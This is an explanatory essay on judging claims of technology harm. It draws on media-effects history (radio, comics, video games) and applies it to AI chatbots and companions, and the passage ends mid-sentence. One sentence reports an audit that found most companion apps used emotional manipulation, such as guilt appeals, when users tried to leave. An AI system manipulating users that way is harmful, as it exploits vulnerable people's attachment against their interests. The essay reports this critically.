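# Telling Real Technology Harms from Moral Panics: Lessons from Media-Effects Research for Claims about AI

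## Technology panics and the two ways to be wrong

Media-effects research is the study of how films, broadcasts, games and online services affect their users. Public worry has driven much of it. Parents, doctors and politicians grew alarmed about the cinema, then radio, comic books, television, video games and social media, and each time some researchers investigated. They found a few of the feared harms, failed to find others, and left many untested. People now make similar claims about artificial intelligence (AI), and the older record is useful because it includes both false alarms and real harms that people missed.

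In 1941 an American pediatrician, Mary Preston, published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and that they took them in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She reported that the children who consumed the most were more nervous and fearful, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health. The psychologist Amy Orben, who discusses the study in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), notes that Americans owned 1.5 million radio sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. She remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio drama. Hardly anyone worries about radio drama now, but people can stop worrying about something without anyone having shown the fear to be wrong.

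### What would have shown Preston right or wrong

Preston made two claims. The first was that over half the children were addicted. That share depends on how she defined addiction, and a looser or stricter definition could have produced almost any figure for the same children. The second was that the dramas were making children nervous and ill. Checking a causal claim like this takes a few statistical ideas, which some invented numbers will illustrate.

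Suppose 100 children who are heavy listeners and 100 who are light listeners fill in a questionnaire on fearfulness. The light listeners average 50 points and the heavy listeners 53. Whether that difference is large depends on how much children's scores vary, which is usually measured by the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a child's score from the average. If the SD is 10 points, the effect size is 0.3 SD, and about 62% of the heavy listeners score above the average light listener, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Researchers who record hours of listening instead of sorting children into two groups usually report a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to +1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and −1 or +1 means a perfect one. A gap of 0.3 SD between two equal-sized groups corresponds to an r of about 0.15.

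None of this shows the cause. Suppose radio has no effect on nervousness, and 40 of 100 children from troubled homes are nervous, compared with 10 of 100 from calm homes. If 80 of the children from troubled homes listen heavily but only 20 of those from calm homes do, then 34 of the 100 heavy listeners will be nervous (32 from troubled homes and 2 from calm ones), compared with 16 of the 100 light listeners. Heavy listeners are about twice as likely to be nervous even though radio has no effect. This is called confounding. A third factor, here the home, affects both the exposure and the outcome, which makes it look as if one causes the other. In a randomised trial, the researcher decides by chance who listens heavily. Each group then gets about 50 children from troubled homes and 50 from calm ones, so about 25 children in each group are nervous and the false effect disappears. Chance assignment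 also rules out another explanation, that nervous children seek out thrillers.

Film researchers had run into this problem nine years before Preston published. Shuttleworth's 1932 paper, *Measuring the Influence of Motion-Picture Attendance on Conduct and Attitudes*, describes how he and Mark May selected 516 children who went to the cinema often and 543 who seldom went, from nearly 6,000, and matched the two groups for sex, age, school grade, intelligence and home background. With few exceptions, the frequent film-goers still did worse. They had lower marks, cooperated less and were less honest at school. Shuttleworth grouped about a hundred such differences into 37 tendencies and could trace only four directly to films, such as a stronger belief that most policemen mistreat suspects. He attributed 24 at least partly to selection, because children who are bored by school and short of things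 to do "would naturally gravitate to the movies". He wrote that his data could not determine whether films or selection mattered more, a caution missing from plenty of later work on newer media.

Shuttleworth also saw that an experiment with one film could not settle parents' complaints, which were about films in general. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had done such experiments well, measuring children's attitudes before and after they watched a film. But a film chosen because it looked likely to have an effect might produce a clear result that does not hold for most films.

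The remaining check is replication, in which a second team repeats the study on new people to see whether they get the same result. This helps because chance alone can produce findings. Shuttleworth's revised attitude test had 343 items. Most researchers today use a threshold that gives a false positive in about one of every twenty tests where no effect exists. At that threshold, about 17 of the items would have shown a difference between two groups of children who did not differ.

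*Chills and thrills* (Dennis, 1998) examined popular and scientific periodicals of the 1930s and 1940s and found that most of the experts they quoted thought radio thrillers were harmless, perhaps even good for children. These experts relied on psychoanalytic ideas about the release of emotion and had little research to support them. Their profession took little interest in the question until television arrived. In a 1939 *New Zealand Listener* item, *Horrors Appeal To Small Boys*, for example, Dr Martin, director of the Australian Institute of Psychology, saw no harm in bloodthirsty serials for the average healthy child. His evidence was that he had grown up reading cheap adventure stories. People who warned of harm were no more rigorous. According to the Otago Daily Times' *THRILLERS RUIN CHILDREN'S TEETH* (1950), a Melbourne dentist believed that radio serials damaged children's teeth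 by jangling their nerves.

Research on frightening television is the closest thing to a later test of Preston's claim. Laura Pearce and Andy Field reviewed 25 years of it and found a fairly small average effect on children's wellbeing, with extreme reactions in a small minority, according to the University of Sussex's *Scary TV's impact on kids is overstated, say psychologists*. Cantor sounds more worried in *Children's Fright Responses to Television and Films*. In her telephone survey in Madison, Wisconsin, 43% of parents said that something on television had frightened their child so much that the fear outlasted the viewing. The two results are compatible, since a fear that outlasts the programme may still be brief, and the parents' recollections had no comparison group. Preston was probably right that some children reacted badly to crime drama, but this research has no bearing on the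 claim that more than half of them were addicted.

### What the word "panic" claims

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972. In his account, people come to see a person, group or thing as a threat to society's values, and the press stereotypes it. Editors, clergy and politicians then denounce it and propose remedies, and the concern later fades or drops out of view. Goode and Ben-Yehuda later turned the idea into a checklist. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) summarises it in five features: growing concern, hostility towards the supposed cause, broad agreement about the threat, disproportion between the described and the actual threat, and volatility (the concern erupts and is short-lived).

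A sociologist can establish four of these by reading newspapers and polling the public. But to establish disproportion, someone must first measure the harm and then compare it with the alarm. A critic who calls a worry a moral panic is therefore claiming that the danger is smaller than people think. The critic may be right, but the label is not evidence for that claim, because it assumes the claim is true.

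Orben's term "technology panic" avoids the difficulty because it leaves open whether the worry is justified. She uses it for a time when the general population is intensely worried about a technology. It is the safer term while the facts are not yet known.

Orben's larger subject is why these episodes keep recurring. She names her model after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder uphill for ever, and divides it into four stages:

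1. **Panic creation.** A new medium takes up a visible share of young people's time, and the public links it to some trend that already worries them, such as delinquency or depression. Technological determinism helps the link along: this is the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. In one survey Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.
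2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain by standing up to an industry on behalf of children, and it spares them harder subjects such as inequality. They hand the search for answers to scientists, along with funding and prestige.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists have no shared theory to carry over from the last medium. They begin by asking whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later separate ages, kinds of content and directions of cause. A researcher was already complaining in 1951 that "we seem to go through the same stages".
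4. **No progress; new panic.** Good evidence arrives too late to guide policy. Then a newer technology draws off the attention, and the old question lapses without an answer.

The fourth stage matters most for anyone inclined to dismiss old fears, because in every case Orben reviews, the public moved on without being reassured by evidence. One weakness of her model is that she built it from well-known panics, so it can't show how often new technologies arrive without causing one. The model also doesn't imply that new technologies are safe. Orben expects truly harmful ones to appear eventually, and she argues that research as currently done would be slow to identify them.

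### Comic books: altered evidence and an unanswered question

The alarm over comic books led to action. By the early 1950s, market surveys put readership among American children above 90%. Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated young delinquents, had been lecturing against comics since the late 1940s. In *Seduction of the Innocent*, Wertham (1954) offered the public a case "thoroughly documented by facts and cases", but the book had no citations or bibliography. Reviewers still admired it, and it helped to prompt televised Senate hearings that year. Publishers responded with the Comics Code of 1954, which SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* classes as defensive self-censorship by the industry. According to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), the Code all but destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, which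 published that account, campaigns for comics and has no reason to play down the damage.

Wertham's papers became widely available at the Library of Congress only in 2010. Carol Tilley, who taught librarianship at the University of Illinois, went to them looking for letters from librarians. In Boing Boing (2013), she describes noticing that the case notes did not match the book. She adds that some of the evidence was unaltered, but Wertham had changed a good deal of it, and University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* gives examples from her 2012 article. He attributed the words of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, to what appear to be five different boys, and left out Carlisle's remark that he had also learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old he had never met, and did not mention her reading disability, her gang membership or her running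 away from home.

Tilley (2019) added further cases in a later lecture, *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies*. Wertham described "Gerald" as an 11-year-old who fired an air gun at a policeman. According to the clinic's notes, the boy was a 12-year-old named Richard who did not own an air gun, and another boy in the group had fired the gun. Richard's favourite comics were about Captain Marvel, and he liked them because ordinary people in them became strong.

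Wertham's alterations are shocking, but his argument would have failed even with accurate notes. He drew his cases mainly from three clinics, so he saw children who were already in trouble. If nine children in ten read comics, then about nine in ten delinquents will read them too, even if comics have no effect. He needed a comparison group, and case notes from his own patients could not supply one. In Dorothy's case, he also cut the facts a reader would need to suspect confounding.

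Tilley's work discredits much of Wertham's evidence, but she did not show that crime comics were harmless, nor did she set out to. Orben points out that adolescent aggression remained a major problem after the restrictions. This is only weak evidence against Wertham, because much else about American childhood was changing in the same years.

### "They were wrong before"

Many people meet a new fear by reciting old ones. Philosophers in ancient Greece worried about writing, eighteenth-century critics about novels, doctors about radio; all of them look silly now, and so, the argument runs, will whoever is worried today. A gentle early version appears in a pamphlet for parents by Frank (1949), who expected families to accept radio, films and comics and to learn to use them as they had learned to use books. (She went on to ask what these media were in fact doing to children, which most people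 who make the argument skip.)

The list is biased because people collect fears that now seem funny and leave out those that proved right. Fears about smoking and leaded petrol, for example, are now treated as part of the history of public health. Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, drew up an early list in 1935, which Orben quotes. It included the automobile among the things that had alarmed parents, alongside the telephone and the "funnies". Few people would now call the car harmless, although the parents she had in mind may not have been thinking of crashes, since her point was that such novelties invaded the privacy of the home.

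Counting untested fears as refuted also distorts the record. Suppose there were 20 fears, and researchers tested eight, finding five baseless and three justified, while the other twelve faded without being tested. Someone who leaves out the three justified fears and counts the twelve untested ones as refuted will report that 17 out of 17 fears were wrong, when researchers refuted only five of the eight they tested.

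Part of the argument holds. If nearly every new medium alarms the public, whether or not it is harmful, then public alarm is almost no help in judging whether a particular medium is harmful. That is a good reason to give alarm little weight as evidence of harm, but it is not a reason to believe the medium is safe.

### False alarm and missed harm

A person who has to decide about a claim of harm can go wrong in two ways.

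| | People act on the claim | People dismiss the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm is real** | Justified warning | Missed harm: users go on getting hurt |
| **The harm is not there** | False alarm: people lose something they valued, and the real cause of the trouble goes unattended | Justified reassurance |

If crime comics did not harm children, the Comics Code belongs in the lower left cell, as a response to a harm that didn't exist. The Code wiped out whole genres, and the concern about comics may have drawn attention away from Dorothy's reading disability. Smoking belonged in the upper right cell for decades, because its harm was real and too little was done about it.

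With a given body of evidence, missing fewer real harms means raising more false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose 20 of 100 claims of harm are true. Researchers using a moderate standard of proof might accept 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, which makes 4 missed harms and 4 false alarms. If a stricter standard led them to accept only half of the true claims and 1% of the false ones, false alarms would fall to about 1 and missed harms would rise to 10. Which standard is better depends on how much harm each error does, which can't be determined statistically. Better studies can reduce both errors, which is the main argument for funding them.

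### ChatGPT and the panic that did not come in 2023

Almost everything written about technology panics was written afterwards, but Dubèl and colleagues tried to study one as it started. They collected 2,056 Dutch news articles that mentioned ChatGPT from January to October 2023, and used software to rate each sentence about it as negative, neutral or positive. Over the same months they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times, with 1,212 usable respondents in the first survey and 750 in the last.

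Awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%, but the alarm that the theory predicts did not follow. The overall tone of the news stayed level, and the share of negative sentences fell. People who saw more coverage heard of ChatGPT sooner, but the tone of the coverage had no detectable influence on what they thought of it. Dubèl and colleagues also report that opinion grew slightly more favourable. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the four waves averaged 3.58, 3.32, 3.54 and 3.59. The improvement is a recovery of about 0.2 SD from a dip in the spring. Opinion ended where it began, slightly below the midpoint, and can fairly be described as mildly and steadily pessimistic rather than panicked.

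Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations for the calm response to ChatGPT. ChatGPT may differ from earlier media because it seemed to threaten skilled workers more than children. Journalists and governments may have learned to handle new technology more calmly. Or the panic may not have happened yet, since earlier panics centred on young people, and few children used chatbots much in 2023. The data end in October 2023 and cannot show which explanation is right. Later events lend the third some support. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe street protests in India, Britain and France and halts to data-centre building from San Francisco to Thailand. However, much of that anger is about electricity, water and jobs, and has little to do with how chatbots affect their users. Dubèl and colleagues also did not measure harm, so the public may have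 been calm because chatbots were safe or because people had missed a harm.

Luccioni and LaCroix call the present mood about AI a moral panic, but one that reverses Cohen's model. In that model, outsiders such as clergy, editors and politicians denounce a group with little power. With AI, they argue, the loudest warnings of catastrophe come from the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build it. They read these warnings as marketing, because saying that a product could end civilisation advertises how powerful it is. They say the warnings also draw attention away from present harms and towards rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow.

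This account of motive is plausible for some of the people involved but fits others badly. Luccioni and LaCroix mention revered researchers who have given the same warnings, as well as open letters with thousands of signatures. A bigger problem, as always with the word "panic", is measurement. Their definition requires outrage far in excess of the objective harm, and nobody has a measurement of catastrophic risk to compare the outrage with. Developers may profit from a warning even if it is true, and they may also profit from reassurance, as comics publishers would have in 1954. A speaker's interest is therefore a reason to check the evidence, but a poor substitute for it.

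## Stating the claim and checking the measures

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners, and a common fear is that they make teenagers lonely. Two people who share this fear may be picturing very different teenagers, such as a curious 13-year-old who has just downloaded an app and a 17-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for two years. Evidence about one may be of little use in judging the other, so anyone judging a claim of harm should first find out exactly what the claim is. A claim is precise enough to check once it settles six points.

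| Point | What to specify | One way of filling it in |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure** | What people use, how, and how much | Chatting with a companion app for 30 minutes a day |
| **Comparison** | What they would do otherwise | Not having the app, and spending the time as they like |
| **Outcome** | What changes, and how anyone would measure it | Score on a standard loneliness questionnaire |
| **Population** | Who is affected | 14-year-olds who have never used a companion |
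| **Duration** | How long the exposure lasts | One year |
| **Scale** | Whether the people around them change too | One teenager starts and her friends do not |

Together these points define the estimand, the quantity a study tries to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (*American Sociological Review*, 2021) argues that researchers must be able to state the estimand of every quantitative study in terms that make sense without a statistical model. "The association between AI use and well-being, adjusted for covariates" does not meet this requirement, because it describes a calculation and leaves open what the researchers wanted to know.

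A good way to settle the six points is to describe the randomised trial that would answer the question if money, ethics and people's cooperation were no obstacle. Medical researchers already do this when they have to work without a real trial. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues ask such researchers to write out the imaginary trial's protocol and explain how their data match it. The protocol has to describe each treatment in enough detail for someone to carry it out. "Less screen time" is too vague because it doesn't specify which screens to switch off or what to do instead.

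The exercise can also show that a real trial answers a different question. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, applies it to the fear that social media has damaged teenagers' mental health. The ideal trial would compare 16-year-olds who had used social media for two years with 16-year-olds who had never used it. Most real trials recruit existing users and ask some of them to stop, often for one to three weeks, so everyone in the trial has already had years of exposure. If those years have left a girl with a habit of comparing herself with others, three weeks off may not end it. The trial would then find little benefit from quitting even though joining had done harm. Felton concludes that small effects in these trials are weak evidence that social media is harmless, but does not conclude that it is to blame.

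### Five claims in one sentence

"AI companions make teenagers lonely" could mean any of the following.

1. **Teenagers who use companions are lonelier than those who don't.** A survey of a representative sample could establish this, but it would not show that companions cause loneliness, because lonely teenagers may seek them out. *I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots with a friend-like manner appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. In interviews with 18 users, reported in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, people often said they had turned to a companion after a bereavement or breakup, or when they were lonely.
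2. **Starting to use a companion makes a teenager lonelier.** The ideal trial would recruit teenagers who had never used one. Researchers could hardly assign children to something they suspect of harm, but they could encourage a random half to stay away from it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which links sustained use to lower well-being, cannot test this claim. It surveyed 1,182 people who were already users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and only 439 of them answered again about a year later.
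3. **Current users would be less lonely if they stopped.** This is what a parent thinking of deleting the app needs to know, and a quitting trial would answer it. Stopping might fail to help even if starting did harm.
4. **Companions make isolated teenagers lonelier, whatever they do to the rest.** ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports a Stanford study of Character.AI users that points this way for people with small social networks. A proper test would compare the effect on isolated teenagers with the effect on others. The researchers would also have to name the subgroup in advance, to guard against chance findings.
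5. **When most teenagers use companions, all of them become lonelier, including those who abstain.** Friends might have less time for one another, for example. Testing this means comparing whole schools or communities.

All five concern loneliness, a common and mostly moderate harm. The UK government's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media* (2026) separates severe outcomes for individual children, such as sexual exploitation and premature death, from the average impact on all children, which can be close to zero even when a few children are severely harmed.

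Even after choosing one of these claims, researchers can get different answers by changing the comparison or the outcome. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The choice of outcome mattered in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but no significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. A journalist could write an accurate but misleading headline from either result.

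The measure of exposure needs the same care. *Living with AI Companions* cites a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) cites another, by the Pew Research Center, in which 64% used interactive AI of any kind. Oddly, the narrower category has the larger share. "Have used" is a looser test than "use", which may explain some of the gap. Jacqueline Nesi, a researcher quoted in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, suggests that some teenagers may also have counted any chatbot as a companion, although the first survey defined the term.

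Some objections to AI companions are moral and don't depend on the companions' effects. A parent may think it wrong for a company to sell a child an imitation of love, however the child feels afterwards, and no study of loneliness could settle that. But moral objections often depend on facts that researchers can check. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as guilt appeals, when users said goodbye. Someone who objects to manipulating children needs to know only that it happens, while someone who says it makes them lonely also needs evidence about loneliness.

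### Why "screen time" is a poor measure

Once the claim is clear, the next step is to check whether the study measured what the claim is about. Research on children and media has often measured screen time, the total hours a person spends with screens. The pediatrician Libby Milkovich told Coffey (2026), in *New AAP 'Screen Time' Recommendations Focus Less on Screens*, that the idea "was created around research on TV viewing". Screen time made some sense as a measure when a household had one screen and everyone used it in the same way.

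Kaye, Orben and colleagues (2020), in *The Conceptual and Methodological Mayhem of "Screen Time"*, found that definitions of screen time conflict. The Oxford English Dictionary counts time on any device, while the World Health Organization leaves out games that require physical movement. They also describe someone who has the television on for an hour, works on a laptop for 25 minutes of that hour and glances at a phone whenever it buzzes. That person could accurately report 60 minutes of screen time, or more than 85 if they count each device separately.

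Combining different activities in one measure can also hide real effects. Suppose an extra half-hour of video calls with friends lowers a teenager's loneliness score by 2 points, and an extra half-hour of disturbing videos raises it by 2. If half of the teenagers with an extra half-hour of screen time spend it on calls and the other half spend it on the videos, a study of total screen time will find no effect, although both activities have one. "Time spent using AI" has the same problem if it combines homework help with simulated romance.

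Total time is a reasonable measure for some claims. If the worry is that screens keep children from sleeping, an hour of lost sleep is just as bad whether the programme was good or poor. But for most questions about mental health, pediatricians are moving away from measuring total time. The American Academy of Pediatrics used to recommend no screens before the age of two and at most two hours a day after that, but dropped the rule in 2016 for lack of evidence. Its technical report, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (2026), calls screen time "just the tip of the iceberg" of families' experience with devices.

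### What people report and what they do

Most studies measure technology use by asking people to estimate their own, and these estimates are often inaccurate. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 44 studies that had both self-reports and automatic logs of phone, internet or social media use. The two correlated at only r = 0.38, so self-reports accounted for about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38 squared). In 49 comparisons of group averages, the reported average was within 5% of the logged one only three times. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct the estimates by subtracting a fixed amount. Logs have faults too, such as counting an app that is only running in the background, but Parry and colleagues reasonably trust them more than memory.

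If these errors are random, they usually make an association look smaller than it is. When they are unrelated to real use and to the outcome, the correlation a study finds will be, on average, the true correlation multiplied by the correlation between reported and real use. For example, if the logs are exact and real use correlates with loneliness at 0.20, a study that relies on reports will find a correlation of about 0.20 × 0.38, or 0.08.

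Errors in self-reported use that are related to the outcome can create an association where none exists. Imagine 100 teenagers who are lonely and 100 who are not, all of whom chat with a companion for exactly 60 minutes a day. If the lonely teenagers guess 75 minutes on average and the others guess 60, a survey will show lonely teenagers using companions 25% more, although usage logs would show no difference.

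This is a realistic danger. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of people's errors was related to their well-being, and a co-author of the meta-analysis writes in Flux that distressed people seem to be even worse at estimating their use. But this would inflate an association only if distressed people mostly overestimated their use. If they mostly underestimated it, a real association could disappear. Without logs, a reader can't tell which has happened.

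### Addiction by questionnaire

Researchers often borrow from alcohol and drug research to measure excessive technology use. The Social Media Craving Scale, for example, was adapted from the Penn Alcohol Craving Scale. Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) tested this practice with a satire in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They took four published social media questionnaires, changed the wording to "spending time with friends", and gave the resulting 37 items to 807 people, recruited mainly through British universities. They then applied a scoring rule that other researchers use, which counts people as addicted if they answer "neither agree nor disagree" or higher on more than half of the items. For spending time with friends, 69% of the participants met that threshold.

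Under this rule, a person who ticked the neutral answer throughout would count as an addict, even in the stricter version, which requires the same minimum answer on every item. Yet the friend questionnaire did well on a standard check of quality. When participants filled it in again four weeks later, their scores on its three parts correlated with the earlier ones at between 0.72 and 0.86. Consistent answers show that a questionnaire measures something stable, which in this case was probably how much people like their friends.

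Some people may still lose control of their use, but the satire shows that a high score on such a scale can't establish that they have. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, counted at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Before calling any behaviour an addiction, they would want convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, meaning trouble coping with ordinary life. They found no such evidence for chatbots, perhaps because few people had looked for it by early 2025, little more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

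Two further problems arise when researchers correlate addiction scores with something else. First, Parry and colleagues found that scores for problematic use correlated with logged use at only 0.25, so we can learn little about hours of use from a link between high scores and depression. Defenders of the scales can fairly reply that addiction is about losing control, and that heavy users may be perfectly happy. Second, the items in a scale can overlap with the outcome being studied. If a scale for dependence on companions includes an item such as "I turn to it when I feel alone", lonely people will score higher on it, and part of the link between dependence and loneliness will come from the wording.

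### The faults AI research could repeat

In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) examined 25 reviews of young people's technology use and mental health to see how such weaknesses had affected the research that reaches the public. They chose the reviews from 3,403 search results, mainly by how much attention each had received online. Twelve were systematic reviews, which are supposed to find and assess all the relevant studies. Eleven of these rated the quality of the studies, but only four took the ratings into account in their main findings. This matters because, in two of the meta-analyses, the effects became smaller or more consistent as study quality rose.

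Mansfield and colleagues sort the faults into five groups: vague theories and questions, poor measures, narrow samples, designs that cannot show cause, and policy advice that goes beyond the findings. They fear that researchers will again treat a new technology as a single force acting on all children. They are especially worried about studies that ask teenagers how often or how long they use AI, which they think may be even worse than asking about social media. AI is now part of search engines, video feeds and school software, so people may use it without noticing and be unable to report it. Use of companion apps is easier to measure, because users know when they open one and the company keeps a record. Researchers can get such records by asking users to request their own data, as privacy laws in several places allow, and donate it.

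Their advice on methods is sound, but their conclusions about policy are less secure. They argue that the link between technology and well-being, after allowing for other influences, is too weak to justify broad policy changes. By their own account, however, most research on social media relies on self-reported use, and random error in those reports would make a real link look weaker than it is. How strong a link has to be before governments act also depends on how much damage a false alarm or a missed harm would do, which they do not weigh. Two of them, Przybylski and Vuorre, declare that they contribute to a research project with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta has promised them no money for it.

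### Signs that a claim has failed

A claim that fails at this stage may still be true, but the evidence offered for it can't show that. Several warning signs are often visible in an abstract or a press release:

- The supposed cause is a whole technology, such as "AI" or "screens", and the claim doesn't mention what people would be doing without it.
- The study and the claim concern different things. The participants were adults and the headline is about children, or the trial lasted three weeks and the worry is about growing up.
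- The same people estimated their own use and rated their own distress, and nobody checked the estimates against logs.
- A report gives the percentage of users who are "addicted" without giving the cut-off, or the cut-off lets neutral answers count.
- The person making the claim can't describe any result that would count against it. The objection may then be a moral one, and a better study won't resolve it.

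## Whether findings replicate: violent video games

A precise claim of harm, based on sensible measures, can still rest on a result that no other team would replicate. Research on violent video games is a useful example. Psychologists have run more than a hundred experiments on whether these games make players aggressive, and they still disagree, largely about which published results to trust.

Psychologists in this field define aggression as any behaviour meant to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm, so a spiteful remark counts. They use "violence" to mean serious physical harm. Nearly all of the research concerns aggression, although people tend to cite it after shootings. According to the main theory, the general aggression model, repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily, which makes aggressive behaviour more likely.

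### The noise-blast experiment

In a typical experiment, a researcher randomly assigns students to play a violent or non-violent game for about 15 minutes. Each student then competes in a reaction-time contest against an opponent who they are told is in another room. The winner of each round can punish the loser with a blast of noise, and the student chooses how loud it is and often how long it lasts. The opponent is fictional, and a computer controls who wins and what blasts the student receives. The researcher treats louder and longer blasts from the student as more aggression.

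Psychologists call this the competitive reaction time task. It is based on a 1967 version that used electric shocks, and Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) report in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* that it is the most common test in laboratory research on aggression. It is a poor substitute for a real fight because nobody disapproves of a loud blast, and a competitive student may send one just to distract the opponent. Students also copy their opponents. In one experiment that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, the events of the previous round accounted for 39% of the variation in the volume a player chose next.

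Participants may also react to what they think the researchers want. Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024), in *The Game Within the Game*, told some people that the researchers hoped to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and told others that the researchers hoped to confirm that they don't. In two experiments, with 788 and 1,182 people, habitual players in the first group looked less aggressive, and the link between violent play and aggression disappeared. They were apparently defending their hobby, so this kind of bias can hide a real effect.

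Random assignment balances differences between players, but the games may differ in more than violence. A shooter may be faster or harder than a puzzle game, and frustration alone could make people turn up the noise. Researchers often test the games beforehand and report no significant difference apart from the violence. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2017), in *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?*, object that an ordinary significance test can never confirm that there is no difference. With 20 players per game, such a test would miss a true difference of 0.5 SD about two times in three. Sceptics make the same mistake when they treat a non-significant result as proof that violent games are harmless.

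A better method is to alter a single game. In another experiment that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, 84 people played versions of the shooter Unreal Tournament 3. Some used a grenade launcher and saw gory deaths, while others used a toy gun that fired tennis balls.

### One task, many scores

A player who sets the volume and duration of a noise in 25 rounds produces 50 numbers, which the researcher must turn into a score. Elson and colleagues found at least 13 published ways to do this. One team used only the first round, because nobody had provoked the player yet. Others averaged all the rounds, or only those after a defeat. Some multiplied volume by duration, or by its square root or logarithm, and some counted how often a player chose 8 or more on a ten-point dial. In an experiment published in 2000, Craig Anderson, a leading proponent of the view that violent games cause aggression,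 and Karen Dill calculated four scores. Only one differed significantly between the groups, but Anderson and Dill wrote of a "convergence of findings".

Elson and colleagues scored the tennis-ball experiment in all these ways, and the table gives some of the p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the violence had no effect. A result with a p-value below 0.05 is usually counted as significant.

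| Score | p-value | What a researcher could have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loud blasts (8 to 10) | below 0.001 | The violent game increased aggression |
| Number of quiet blasts (1 to 3) | 0.002 | The violent game reduced aggression |
| Average volume | 0.074 | No significant effect |
| Average duration | 0.334 | No significant effect |
| Volume in the first round | 0.779 | No significant effect |

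People who played the violent version sent more loud blasts and more quiet ones, which cancelled out in the average. The p-value for loud blasts is too low to dismiss as one chance result among 13, but it's hard to see why more aggressive people would also send more quiet blasts.

If the 13 scores were unrelated, a game with no effect would still produce at least one significant result about 49% of the time. The scores overlap, so the chance of a false positive is smaller, though still above the 5% a reader would assume. None of the 13 scores showed a significant effect in the largest of the three experiments, which had 214 players.

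The number of scoring methods has grown since. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, cite a count of more than 155 across about 125 papers. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends this flexibility, arguing that different research questions need different versions of the task. That is reasonable if researchers choose the score before they see the data. The choice may also matter less for some questions. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) reports that the task's relation to personality traits varies only slightly with the scoring. But when an effect is small, a slight change can move it across the threshold for statistical significance.

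Researchers have measured exposure just as loosely. Przybylski and Weinstein describe three papers that drew on one survey of young people in Singapore but measured violent play differently. In one, a game counted as more violent if its players rarely helped each other. Another did not identify the questions it used. A 2014 paper based on the survey linked aggressive games to real-life aggression and received wide press coverage. Quillette's *Bad Data Analysis and Psychology's Replication Crisis* (2019) describes growing doubts about the data.

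### What the journals left out

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. In 2010 Anderson and colleagues published the most influential one on violent games. It covered experiments, one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time, and found effects of about r = 0.2. For experiments on aggressive behaviour, r was 0.21, or a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations between the two groups. Anderson and colleagues saw little sign of publication bias, and a sympathetic psychologist wrote that they had nailed the coffin shut on doubts about the effect. Ferguson and Kilburn disputed the estimates the same year in *Much Ado About Nothing*, but the more damaging criticism came in 2017.

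Publication bias can make every published study show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose that a game has no effect and that many teams test it with 25 players in each group. By chance, about one team in 40 will get a significant result in the expected direction. If journals publish only those results, the published effects will average about 0.66 SD. Teams with 400 players per group will be misled equally often, but their published effects will average only about 0.17 SD because chance differences between large groups are small.

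A reader can sometimes detect publication bias because the effects shrink as the studies get larger. A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its effect size along the bottom and its precision up the side. If journals publish everything, the large studies cluster at the top and the small ones scatter evenly to the left and right below them, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one lower corner of the funnel is empty.

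Several methods try to estimate what the average would have been without the bias:

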